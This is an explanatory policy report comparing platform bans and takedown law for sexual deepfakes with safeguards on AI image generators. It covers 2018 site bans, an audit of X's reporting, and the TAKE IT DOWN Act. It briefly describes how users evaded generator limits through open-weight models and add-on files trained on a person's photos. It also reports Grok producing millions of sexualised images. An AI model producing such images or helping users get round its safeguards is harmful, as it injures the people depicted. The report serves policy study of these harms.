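# Platform bans and takedown rules for sexual deepfakes as a precedent for governing harmful AI outputs

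## Sexual deepfakes, platforms and generators: what is being compared

A sexual deepfake is a realistic synthetic or altered image, video or recording that shows an identifiable person nude or in a sexual act without that person's consent. The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning" and "fake" and dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user of that name posted pornographic videos in which famous women's faces replaced those of the performers. Reddit banned the forum that grew up around those videos in February 2018, and other websites have since adopted their own bans. In May 2025 the United States enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request.

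The bans and the Act apply to platforms, meaning services that host or display what their users post, and they deal with images that already exist. A generator is a service that uses an AI model to produce new text, images or video when a user asks. Its images do not exist until someone requests them, and the company running it relies on safeguards, meaning any measures by which a generator prevents, refuses or blocks a harmful output. Platform rules have the longer record, which makes them a natural precedent for governing generators, but how good a precedent they are depends on how much the two situations have in common.

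### What the terms cover

Sexual deepfakes are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which also includes authentic intimate images shared without consent. The conduct is called image-based sexual abuse, which *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) defines as taking, creating or sharing intimate images without consent, or threatening to share them. Sexual images of children are classed separately as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and consent is irrelevant to them because a child cannot give it. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) adds that NCII must depict a real, identifiable adult, whereas some definitions of CSAM cover images of children who do not exist.

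Newspapers and many academics still write "deepfake pornography". Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) explain in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that activists object to "pornography" because it falsely implies consent and legitimacy. "Child pornography" has gone out of use for much the same reason. Döring and Le (2026) keep "deepfake pornography" in the title of their encyclopedia-style entry but call terms that emphasize non-consent more precise. The literature has not settled on one of these terms, and they differ in scope. Ding and colleagues include threats to make or share an image, while Mai and colleagues mean only the image. Prevalence figures from different studies are therefore seldom comparable.

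### Who appears in the images

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where some users request sexual images of particular people and others make them. Of the 24,105 sexual deepfakes they identified, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of that increase comes from where the researchers looked, since some of the earlier work examined a marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets. The software that sorted celebrities from everyone else was also right only 88% of the time on a test set, so the new figure is best read as "roughly half", which is still far higher than 4.7%.

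Surveys reach people whose images never appear on a public board. Döring and Le cite a survey across ten countries in which 2.2% of adults said they had been victims. In a later survey they cite, across three countries, 3.2% admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share such images, and 18% had viewed them. The admission rate in the later survey ranged from 2.6% in the United States to 6.1% in the United Kingdom, according to PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*. These figures are probably too low, because people under-report their own misconduct and victims can only report abuse they know about.

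The figures for children are higher. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year, a number scaled up from household surveys of about 1,000 children aged 12 to 17 in each country. In some of those countries the rate was one child in 25. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 1,314 American teenagers and found that 8% had made AI-generated sexual content of some kind. That category is broader than sexual deepfakes, but 63% of those who had made such content, or knew someone who had, said it showed themselves or people they knew.

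Public collections of sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly depict women, yet men report image-based sexual abuse of all kinds about as often as women do. Interviews with ten perpetrators and fifteen victims in Australia, reported by Flynn, Powell and colleagues in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, suggest one reason. Two of the men described making fakes of male friends for a laugh, one for bachelor parties and the other to tease a friend for "acting a bit gay". Such images would count in a survey but may never reach a public site. Umbach and colleagues found that women report greater harm than men.

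According to the same interviews, perpetrators mostly sent the images by private message, to the victim or to people the victim knew. One man, who had been involved with an employee, shared fakes of her in workplace WhatsApp groups and in another group that included her adult daughter. Four victims received demands for money. Döring and Le add that people use such images to shame women journalists and politicians out of public life. They also point to a victim whom most accounts leave out, the pornography performer whose body appears under someone else's face.

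Sexual deepfakes can harm the person depicted even when viewers know they are fake. Many tools stamp their output as fake, but Ding and Suresh (2025) argue in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that the humiliation and damage to reputation follow anyway. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise concludes that identifying such content as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm. Labels and watermarks, a common remedy for political fakes, therefore do little for the person depicted. In a police-commissioned survey by Crest Advisory in England and Wales, 92% of people called sexual deepfakes harmful, though most thought crimes such as phone theft were worse.

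### How the tools changed

Before AI, making a convincing fake required skill with Photoshop. The face-swap programs that spread from 2017 automated part of the work, but their results were uneven. They also required technical knowledge and many pictures of the person, which is one reason celebrities were the first targets. By 2019, an app could turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude at the press of a button. It failed on pictures of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women.

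The change came in 2022 with general-purpose models, which could draw nearly anything from a written description and for which the harmful use was only one of many. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two releases from that year. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, removed sexual material from the training data, and screened both the requests and the pictures. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual deepfakes of particular people. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its parameters and run it on their own computer. Models derived from it became standard tools for making sexual deepfakes.

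At first such a model could depict only famous people. Users got round this by training small add-on files on pictures of one person. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that some makers of these files had used around 200 photographs, but many had used as few as 20. One tutorial advertised the job as 15 minutes' work on a consumer computer. Most people, though, don't have even 20 clear photographs of a colleague or a stranger.

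Current models have removed that limit too. They take one photograph and a sentence, and return an altered picture or a short video. Cui and colleagues' data show that this affects who gets targeted. People who were not celebrities made up 53% of the images but 60% of the videos, which are now usually made from a single photograph. Nudification services are apps or sites built to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Their users press a button instead of writing a sentence, and some services charge as little as six cents an image. One of the Australian perpetrators told Flynn and colleagues that he had "literally Googled it". General-purpose chatbots can also make sexual deepfakes, as users of Grok showed on X in December 2025.

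### From request to search result

Suppose a man saves a photograph of a woman he works with from her public profile. Several companies have already made choices that affect what he can do with it, including whether to leave sexual images in an image generator's training data and whether to keep the trained model on a server or release it for download.

He uploads the photograph to a generator and types what he wants. Most safeguards apply at this step. The operator can check the words and the photograph, and can refuse the request or suspend his account. If the request gets through, the operator can still examine the finished picture before delivering it. After delivery, the operator has almost no control over the file. A hidden watermark may later help an investigator trace which model made the picture, but it will not stop the user from sending it.

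Next he posts it, and platform rules begin to apply. A ban makes clear that the site forbids the image and gives moderators grounds to delete it. In practice, the platform often deletes it only through notice and takedown, a procedure that requires it to remove a particular item after someone reports it. Before the woman can report the image, she has to learn that it exists. Most of the victims in the Australian study heard from the perpetrator, family or friends, and one learned from an email whose sender she could not identify. If he had sent the image only to a private chat group, she might never have known, and a public platform would have had nothing to remove.

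By then other people may have saved the picture and posted it elsewhere. A stay-down rule requires platforms to keep copies of a removed item from being posted again. To find copies, platforms compute a perceptual hash of each new upload and compare it with a list of known hashes. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the image.

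Search engines bring new viewers to sexual deepfake sites. The independent researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures, and when she paired a name with the word "deepfake", 99.69% of the searches returned a site devoted to sexual deepfakes on the first page. A search engine is one kind of supplier, a firm that a site or app depends on. Hosts, app stores, advertising networks and payment processors are also suppliers. Pressure on suppliers can cripple a site that ignores complaints. It can also cause displacement, the movement of an activity to other sites after one site bans it or closes.

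Ding and colleagues map eleven kinds of technology along this path and note that the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty applies to only one of them, distribution channels. The duty does not cover the tools used to make the images, so a woman who gets one picture deleted may face another the next day, and she has to find and report each one herself.

### Removing an item and refusing a request

When a woman asks a platform to take down a sexual deepfake of her, she tells it where the image is, that she is the person in it, and that she never agreed to it. Moderators can check her claim against a fixed file, and their answer holds for every copy. When the image was generated, the generator had only a stranger's photograph and a customer's written prompt, with no complaint from the person depicted.

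Rules of the first kind rely on a complaint, so applying them to generators requires the operator to recognise from the request alone that it concerns a real person and a sexual result. Mai and colleagues show that this is legally unsettled, since existing guidance does not say how closely an output must resemble someone before that person counts as identifiable. It is also technically difficult, because the operations that undress a photograph are ordinary editing functions with many innocent uses. An operator can avoid the question of consent by refusing every sexual image of anyone who looks real. This also turns away adults who want such pictures of themselves, which is a fairly small loss in this case. The loss might be large for other harmful outputs, where dangerous and legitimate requests can be worded alike.

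Hash matching does not transfer well to generators either. A perceptual hash finds copies of an image that somebody has already reported, but a generator's output is new each time, so there is no earlier report to match. The operator has to judge whether each output is the kind of image that is prohibited, and will wrongly block some and wrongly allow others. Platforms that rely on hashes mostly avoid this problem because a person has already decided that the original should be removed.

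Generator safeguards, on the other hand, act earlier than takedowns. A picture can spread through a group chat in the 48 hours allowed for its removal, while a refusal takes seconds and leaves no image to copy. A refusal also doesn't depend on the victim reporting anything. Nearly a third of victims in Umbach and colleagues' survey had neither reported image-based sexual abuse nor told anyone about it. An effective safeguard protects these people too, whereas a notice procedure cannot help them.

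Platforms and generators also differ in responsibility. Notice and takedown makes sense for a company that cannot know what each of its millions of users has posted until someone reports it. A generator's operator receives every request and its own model produces every output, so lack of notice is a much weaker excuse. A rule that applied only after notice would arguably require too little of the operator.

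All of this assumes that a company stands between the user and the model. Mai and colleagues note that when someone runs an open-weight model at home, the developer can no longer see or refuse their requests. Displacement may also weaken generator refusals more than it weakens platform bans. An image that moves from a large site to an obscure one usually loses most of its audience, whereas a user who switches to a generator that allows the request still gets the picture he wanted. Kamachee and colleagues reply that obstacles reduce harm even when they stop only some people. If so, the value of a refusal depends on how hard it is to find and use another generator.

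## The 2018 bans and how unevenly sites enforced them

Between 26 January and 7 February 2018, five companies said they would not allow sexual deepfakes: the chat service Discord, the GIF host Gfycat, the pornography site Pornhub, Twitter (now X) and Reddit. They all acted under their own terms of service, several of them just after a journalist had asked about the videos.

### How the bans came about

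Discord was the first to act. Some of its users had opened a server called "deepfakes", with separate channels for general discussion, pictures to train the software on, and finished videos. About 150 people had logged in on the Friday when a reporter contacted the company, according to Business Insider's *Discord just shut down a chat group dedicated to sharing porn videos*. Discord closed the server shortly afterwards, citing what Sophos News (2018) described as its policy against revenge porn.

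Many of the clips on Reddit's deepfakes forum were links to files stored on Gfycat. In late January, forum members noticed that their clips were disappearing. One member, quoted in Gizmodo's *The Purge of AI-Assisted Fake Porn Has Begun*, pointed out that even botched fakes that resembled nobody had been deleted, and concluded that someone at Gfycat was deleting everything the forum linked to. By 31 January, the company had confirmed to The Next Web (2018) that the removals were deliberate.

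Pornhub announced its ban on 6 February in a statement to Motherboard, Vice's technology section. Twitter followed almost at once. After a Motherboard reporter asked the company about an account that posted deepfakes, Twitter suspended it within hours, Vice reported. By then Reddit had left Motherboard's questions unanswered for 12 days. The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018) described Reddit on 7 February as one of the largest sites that had not yet banned deepfakes.

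Reddit closed the forum the same day, at about 1 p.m. US Eastern time. The forum had nearly 90,000 subscribers, according to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018). A spokesperson said that Reddit wanted to be "a welcoming, open platform for all" and didn't mention the other companies' bans or the press coverage.

Some of these decisions may already have been under way when reporters called. Pornhub said that users had begun flagging the videos and that it was removing them. But Discord and Twitter each acted within hours of being asked about a specific server or account, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

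### What the rules covered

Only Reddit rewrote its rules. The others decided that sexual deepfakes broke rules they already had.

| Site | Rule | How the company expected to find the images | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | Existing ban on non-consensual pornography | Its own investigation | Closure of the server and a permanent ban for its users |
| Gfycat | General right to delete "objectionable" content | Its own search, later with software | Deletion |
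| Pornhub | Existing ban on non-consensual content | Flags from users and a removal form | Deletion |
| Twitter | Existing ban on intimate media produced or shared without consent | Not specified | Suspension of the original poster and of accounts devoted to such posts |
| Reddit | New rule that names faked depictions | Reports from the person depicted | Ban for users who post the images and for forums focused on them |

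Reddit's earlier rule, from 2015, covered nude or sexual images "taken or posted without their permission". Gizmodo noted that this was difficult to apply to deepfakes because the naked body does not belong to the person whose face is on it. Arguably, nobody had "taken" a nude picture of that person. Naked Security's *Deepfake porn videos banned by Reddit, Twitter, Pornhub* reported that the new rule replaced "taken" with "created" and added "including depictions that have been faked". Twitter's rule already used the wording "produced or distributed", which was broad enough to cover a fake.

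Reddit's 2015 rule applied to any such image "posted or linked to" on the site, as Motherboard reported when the rule was introduced. Some forum members had nevertheless expected that linking to the videos would protect them, since Reddit did not store the files, but it did not. A rule limited to hosted files would have left the main meeting place of deepfake makers untouched.

Reddit also closed older forums where people had shared Photoshopped nudes of celebrities and YouTubers for years. It left open three offshoots of the deepfakes forum that carried no pornography, including one named after FakeApp, the program most people used to make the videos. Reddit had therefore banned the images but not discussion of how to make them. Discord's closure went further because it also removed the channel where users collected training pictures.

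Reddit planned to rely on what it called "first-party reports" to enforce its ban, with some attention to context, according to The Week's *Deepfakes*. Only the person in the image can make such a report, which settles whether they consented. Pornhub also accepted flags from ordinary users, who can spot an obvious fake of a film star but can't tell whether a stranger agreed to appear in a video.

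### After the announcements

In April 2018 Charlie Warzel of BuzzFeed News searched Pornhub for "deepfake" and found more than 70 videos. Pornhub had blocked the plural "deepfakes" as a search term but not the singular or the two-word spelling, according to The Next Web's *Pornhub promised to ban ‘deepfakes’ videos. And it failed miserably* (2018). That count is a minimum, because the search could find only videos labelled as deepfakes. The labelled videos were also the easiest for Pornhub to find, since its staff could have run the same search.

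Gfycat had announced a more ambitious approach, in which one program would search the web for a higher-quality original of each uploaded clip while another identified the faces in it. Together, the two programs should reveal when a celebrity's face had been put on someone else's footage. About half a year after the ban, Vice's *Gfycat's AI Solution for Fighting Deepfakes Isn't Working* found some of the best-known early fakes still at their original addresses. Gfycat said it had not run the software on the 40 million files uploaded before the launch, because that would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It relied on user reports for those files.

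The company deleted the clips after the reporter sent links to them. The reporter then uploaded one of them as a new file, and it was still up several hours later. The work of checking old files cannot explain that failure, because this upload was new and showed a famous face, the case the software was supposed to handle.

The wording of a ban is a poor guide to how thoroughly a company will enforce it. Gfycat had the vaguest rule of the five sites and carried out the most energetic early purge, but its enforcement lapsed within months. Reddit had the most precise rule, but its closure of a well-known forum is little evidence of how it treated individual posts elsewhere on the site.

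Pornhub made a larger change in 2020, when it removed all videos from unverified uploaders. This restricted who could post instead of relying on identifying individual fakes. 404 Media, a technology news site, still found a deepfake there later, and Pornhub disabled the video after the reporter asked about it.

### The forms victims had to use

A ban that depends on reports works only as well as the reporting process. *Reporting Revenge Porn* (De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues, 2021) examined how victims could report real or faked intimate images on 45 sites and apps. The sample included social networks, messaging apps, image hosts, general forums, 12 pornographic video sites and five sites devoted to deepfakes. A specialist in criminal law and cybercrime followed each reporting route and counted the steps.

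Only 24 of the 45 sites let a user report a particular picture or video. Of those, seven named the offence in their menus, nine offered only broader categories such as nudity or harassment, and eight gave the victim an empty text box. Twitter users had to select "abusive or harmful" and then a category for private information and hacked materials, neither of which obviously describes a fabricated nude. Ten of the 45 had a dedicated page for such abuse.

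The streaming site Twitch required the most steps, at six. Twitter, YouTube and Tumblr required five and Pornhub only two, so a short form did not mean that a site was free of deepfakes. The totals include sites that exist to share this material, which De Angeli and colleagues chose deliberately, and the lack of a report button on those sites is probably intentional. The analysis stopped at the end of the form, so it could not show whether a report led to removal.

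Five years later, the reporting forms on the largest sites still differed widely. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) examined the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026. Reddit made "Non-consensual intimate media" one of its main reporting categories. Facebook and Instagram placed it under bullying or adult content, and TikTok under violence or sexual content. Snapchat's main option read "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes", which assumes that the victim had taken nude pictures.

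None of the seven gave a clear timetable for a decision. TikTok and X told users that a reported item would disappear from their own feeds but remain visible to everyone else. A victim could easily conclude that the site has removed the picture. Harlan and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which more than half of those who reported intimate image abuse never heard back from the platform.

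### The audit of X

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on X to find out how a platform handles reports. They posted sexual images themselves, reported half under X's policy on non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement, and checked which ones X removed.

The team, most of them at the University of Michigan, used an AI model to make five nude pictures of women who did not exist, each shown from the waist up with her face visible. They ran every picture through facial recognition software and several reverse image searches, and used only those that matched no real person. All five women were white and appeared to be in their mid-twenties to mid-thirties, because the researchers wanted to keep differences in race and age from affecting the results.

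They then created ten new accounts, each of which posted all five pictures with the same three pornographic hashtags, making 50 posts. After 10 to 12 days, in which X could have found the images unprompted, the researchers reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts as non-consensual nudity. About a week later, they reported the other 25 for copyright infringement. They submitted each report separately, from accounts in the invented women's names, and kept the wording as similar as they could. The nudity reports said "This is a photo of me", the copyright reports claimed ownership of the copyright, and both said that the woman did not consent to the post.

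Within 25 hours, X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement. The fastest removal took about 13 hours and the average was just over 20. X removed none of the 25 images reported as non-consensual nudity during the three weeks of observation. It temporarily suspended all five accounts named in the copyright reports and emailed them about the complaints. The five accounts reported for nudity received no penalty or notice, although X's policy called for the immediate and permanent suspension of anyone who originally posted such an image.

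The gap is too wide to be chance, but the 50 reports were not independent decisions. X removed all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the copyright result may reflect closer to five decisions than 25. The posts also averaged only eight views each. X might have responded faster to an image that was spreading, though most victims are not famous and an image can do harm even if very few people see it.

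The copyright form required a street address, a link to the original image and a legal declaration, while the nudity form required official identification. The invented women had no genuine identification, which could conceivably have counted against their reports, but X never asked for anything further during the experiment. In an earlier trial run, X had requested more information when the researchers sent a copyright notice that was too brief.

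The university's ethics board ruled the study outside its remit because it involved no human subjects. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that such boards are not enough. They acknowledge that the image models they used were probably trained on pictures of people who never agreed to it. They chose X partly because it has no volunteer moderators who would have had to see the images, and they did not try to attract viewers. They also used copyright claims for a purpose the law was not written to serve, but their 25 claims added little to the more than 150,000 that X received in a year.

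The experiment covered one company, X, over about four weeks in 2024, before the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect on 19 May 2026. It therefore shows how X treated reports when only its own policy required it to act. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Li's interpretation of the result, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," and announces that a leading conference on social computing accepted the paper for publication in October 2026. The paper first circulated in 2024.

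### Why enforcement differed

The audit is the best evidence that legal exposure matters, because both halves tested the same company with the same pictures. A site that ignores a valid copyright notice risks liability for its users' infringement, while X faced no comparable federal risk for ignoring a report of non-consensual nudity. Reddit had behaved similarly a decade earlier. When hacked nude photographs of celebrities spread across the site in 2014, it refused to remove them without copyright notices, according to Plagiarism Today's *Reddit’s Non-Stand Against Revenge Porn*.

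Li's conclusion is still somewhat too strong as a general rule. Discord, Gfycat and Twitter all removed deepfakes in 2018 without a legal duty to do so. Reporters were asking them questions, and bad publicity seems to have created some of the pressure that legal risk created for copyright. But publicity is much less dependable. Gfycat deleted the particular clips that a reporter sent it, and Pornhub disabled the particular video that 404 Media asked about. Journalists in 2018 were also writing mainly about film stars, and a woman whose former partner posts a fake of her usually has no reporter contacting the site for her.

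Staffing is also part of the explanation. When Reddit introduced its 2015 rule, it asked victims to write to a general contact address, and Digital Trends predicted a lot of extra work for the paid employees who enforced the rules for millions of users. Gfycat said in its defence that it was "still a startup". Large companies have more money but do not necessarily spend it on enforcement. Harlan and colleagues point to mass layoffs in the teams that handle abuse reports and a shift towards automation. The X audit cannot fully separate the effects of staffing from those of law. Copyright reports may have gone to a well-run department and nudity reports to a neglected one, although legal risk gives a company good reason to run its copyright department well.

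Enforcement also depends on what a site allows and how it makes money. If a site bans all nudity, a moderator can delete a sexual deepfake without asking whether anyone consented. X allows consensual pornography, as did 34 of the 45 sites De Angeli and colleagues examined, and on such sites a fake looks much like permitted content. Strict enforcement can also reduce a company's revenue. Apple and Google both forbid nudification apps in their stores, yet a 2026 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, cited by Harlan and colleagues, found that the apps it turned up by searching the stores had earned more than $122 million.

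### AI companies' usage policies

Like the 2018 bans, an AI company's usage policy, which limits what customers may do with its models, is a private rule that the firm writes, interprets and can change. Firms can make very different choices, as those behind DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion did. Outside pressure can also influence these rules. Civitai, a site where users share AI models, banned models designed to imitate real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

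Companies currently have different rules for protecting real people from sexual deepfakes. Civitai's ban applies to the model itself, even before anyone has made a sexual image with it. htxt reported in 2023 that Reddit permits AI-generated sexual media as long as the people in it are fictional. Discord includes AI-generated sexual imagery in its definition of non-consensual content. Harlan and colleagues found that Meta, Snapchat and Reddit expressly forbid offering to "nudify" someone, while the guidelines of X, TikTok and Google do not mention it.

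Rules written for posts do not always work for AI generators. Meta's policy on adult sexual exploitation covers AI-generated images, but Meta looks for a sign that the person depicted did not consent to the image being shared. The sign can be a vengeful caption, a news report or police record, or a complaint from that person. These signs normally appear only after someone has published the image, so they cannot help a company decide whether to fulfil a request to generate one.

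A company can adopt a usage policy and then fail to enforce it without breaking any law, which was also the main weakness of the 2018 bans. Harlan and colleagues argue that the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves the duties of AI companies unclear when they build image tools but do not host what users post. They also cite an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok produced 3 million sexualised images of adults and children within days of X adding its image editor to the site's main interface in late 2025. That figure covers more than sexual deepfakes, but it shows how quickly weak enforcement can matter when the company's own software makes the images.

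An AI company can at least build its policy into the product, so that the model refuses a request without a victim having to complain. Enforcement still depends on whether the company is willing to pay for the safeguard and put up with customers who dislike it. The same commercial pressures weakened the platform bans.

Outsiders can also test a generator more directly than they can test a platform. Researchers could adapt Li and colleagues' method by submitting photographs of invented people and counting how often the service produces nude images of them. Anyone could then compare the refusal rate with the written policy, and the test would not use a real woman's picture. It would miss safeguards that recognise famous names or faces, and a single test would soon be out of date because the company could change its model the following week.

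A US intelligence spending bill that a Senate committee approved in May 2026 would give some AI companies a financial reason to enforce such policies. It would require the intelligence agencies to check AI models for safeguards against sexual images of children and non-consensual images of adults, and to remove any application not shown to have them from national security systems. Harlan and colleagues think the bill might encourage developers to improve their protections, but it would put direct pressure only on companies that want the agencies as customers.

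## How notice and takedown works, and what the law now requires

The copyright reports that worked on X relied on section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US Congress passed in 1998. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove NCII, keeps the DMCA's sequence of notice and removal and adds a deadline, but it leaves out the steps that let a poster contest a removal.

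### The copyright procedure

A website can owe damages for infringing files that its users upload, but Section 512 gives hosts immunity from those damages if they follow a set procedure. A host that ignores a notice loses the immunity and has to defend itself under ordinary copyright law, where damages can reach $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. Most large hosts therefore comply with notices.

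The procedure begins when a copyright owner or their agent sends the host a signed notice. The sender must identify the work and the infringing file, give enough information to find the file, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they have authority to act for the owner. The host then has to remove the file "expeditiously", though section 512 doesn't set a specific number of hours. The host need not search for other copies, but it must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

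The host tells the uploader about the removal, and the uploader can send a counter-notice, a signed statement, again under penalty of perjury, that they believe in good faith that the host removed the file by mistake. The uploader has to give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and, without having to decide who is right, restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court first.

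Under the DMCA, an uploader harmed by a knowingly false notice can sue the sender for damages, but this has deterred few people. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) includes a comparison of the two laws by law professor Eric Goldman. He calls the DMCA's damages provision "a complete failure" and knows of no perjury prosecution over an excessive copyright claim, though he thinks the threat may keep some senders honest. If he is right, adding the same penalties to the TAKE IT DOWN Act would not stop many false requests either.

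### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The Act passed the House by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate by unanimous consent, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General. One part makes it a crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), real or fake, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The other part is the removal duty, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced since 19 May 2026.

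The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) applies to any "covered platform", meaning a website, online service or app that is open to the public and meets one of two tests. Either it "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content", or its regular business includes publishing, curating or hosting NCII or making it available. Broadband providers and email services are exempt. So are services that mainly show material they selected themselves, such as a news site with a comment section, unless NCII is part of their business.

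ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that Congress did not define "primarily". Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, conclude that the "primarily" test seems to apply to each service separately, so a company could have to comply for one photo-sharing app even if most of its business is something else. The FTC's guidance for businesses lists social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming as examples of covered services.

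**Which images count.** The Act covers "intimate visual depictions", which broadly means images of exposed genitals, an exposed anus or a woman's exposed nipples, or of sexual conduct. CyberScoop reported that a fake picture of someone in a bikini may fall outside this definition. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, says a court could decide that platforms need not remove fakes at all, because the removal part of the Act mentions only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal part also mentions "digital forgeries". The reading that includes fakes seems stronger, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. The FTC applies the removal duty to both.

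**What a request contains.** The person depicted, or someone authorised to act for them, has to supply four things in writing:

- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, with any relevant details
- contact information

The Act does not require proof of identity or a declaration under penalty of perjury. Miers also objects that the second item is too loose and might oblige a platform to act on a description such as "nudes of me from college". But the DMCA also asks for information "reasonably sufficient" to locate the file, so any practical difference will depend on how strictly the FTC and the courts read that phrase.

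The platform must remove the image "as soon as possible", and no later than 48 hours after it receives a valid request. Within the same 48 hours, it must make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". Miers calls this a soft duty to monitor the whole site. The wording is narrower, since a cropped or recompressed copy is arguably not identical and the platform may not "know" of a copy nobody has reported. But the FTC tells businesses that they must find duplicates and that the person depicted does not have to report each one. The FTC only recommends using hashes to stop the image from reappearing later, so the Act does not impose a stay-down duty.

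**Immunity.** A platform is immune from claims over removing an image if it acted in good faith and the facts or circumstances made unlawful publication "apparent", even if the image turns out to be lawful. ZwillGen takes the "apparent" condition as a sign that Congress expected platforms to look into the facts as well as check that a form was complete. Goldman thinks the immunity will change little, because US law already protected platforms that chose to remove content.

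**Penalties.** The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation. Goldman warns that one missed request might be enough for a case. However, the Act penalises a failure to "reasonably comply", which gives a platform some defence for an isolated mistake. The victim cannot readily bring the case herself because the FTC Act gives her no express right to sue, as JD Supra's *Abusive Images Are Posted on an Online Platform* explains. A platform might also invoke Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from many claims over user posts. The Congressional Research Service considers it an open question whether Section 230 applies, because Congress did not say how the two laws fit together.

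### The missing counter-notice

The TAKE IT DOWN Act provides no counter-notice procedure for people whose lawful images are removed. A platform may offer an appeal voluntarily, but the Act gives it no legal protection for restoring an image, and it risks a penalty if it restores one that the Act required it to remove. The DMCA, by contrast, protects a host that restores a file after following the counter-notice procedure.

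Congress could not simply have copied the DMCA's counter-notice process. If the man who posted the picture had sent a counter-notice, the host would have forwarded it to the woman in the picture and restored the picture about two weeks later unless she had filed a lawsuit. Many victims cannot afford a lawsuit, and a public one would draw attention to the image. A film studio with a legal department can meet that requirement much more easily.

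Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post must give the poster its reasons, and all but small platforms must consider the poster's complaint free of charge. The poster can then take the dispute to an independent body. The image can stay offline throughout, and the victim does not have to sue anyone. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones.

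| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | EU Digital Services Act | UK Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | The person depicted or an authorised representative | Anyone | Users and other people the content affects |
| Deadline | 48 hours after a valid request | No fixed limit, but decisions must be "timely" | "Swiftly" once the platform knows; in February 2026 the government announced plans for a 48-hour limit for intimate images |
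| Poster's remedy | None | Reasons, a complaint to the platform and an outside dispute body | A complaint to the platform |
| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

### One request, hour by hour

Suppose a woman finds a sexual deepfake of herself on an image-sharing site. At 9 a.m. on a Friday she opens the site's removal form, pastes in the link, types her name as a signature, states that she did not consent, and gives her email address. In its guidance, the FTC says the site should make this easy even if she has no account, and should give her a tracking number.

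The 48 hours start when the site receives a valid request, but lawyers disagree about what "valid" means. According to ZwillGen, a request might be valid as soon as the woman has completed every item, or only if the picture really is NCII. The second reading would give the site a reason to investigate, but it would have to do so within the 48 hours.

A moderator opens the request on Friday afternoon. According to Goldman, the site would need to establish whether it can find the picture, whether anyone in it is identifiable, whether that person made the complaint, whether the picture is intimate, whether she consented, and whether a legal privilege protects it. The site then has to look for copies and check each one the same way, because a copy might appear in a different context, such as a documentary. The moderator may have nothing to compare with the face in the picture. The site could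 ask the woman for identification, but the Act does not say that asking pauses the deadline. Deleting the picture takes a few seconds and carries almost no legal risk.

The site must remove the picture and any known identical copies by 9 a.m. on Sunday, since the Act makes no exception for weekends. The FTC advises the site to then tell the woman what it did, but the Act doesn't require this.

If the man uploads the same file on Sunday evening, she may have to start again. Goldman notes that the Act has no repeat-offender rule like the DMCA's, so in theory a site could keep removing the same picture from the same account, waiting for a new request each time. She also has to send a separate request to every other site that hosts the picture.

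If the site does nothing, she can report it to the FTC from Sunday morning. On the complaint form, according to an FTC video, she states which platform she is reporting, where the image is, and what happened when she asked for its removal. She can include up to five images in a report if they are all on one platform, and she need not list duplicates or share details about herself. She can also complain if she could not find a removal form or if it was broken, according to a separate FTC alert.

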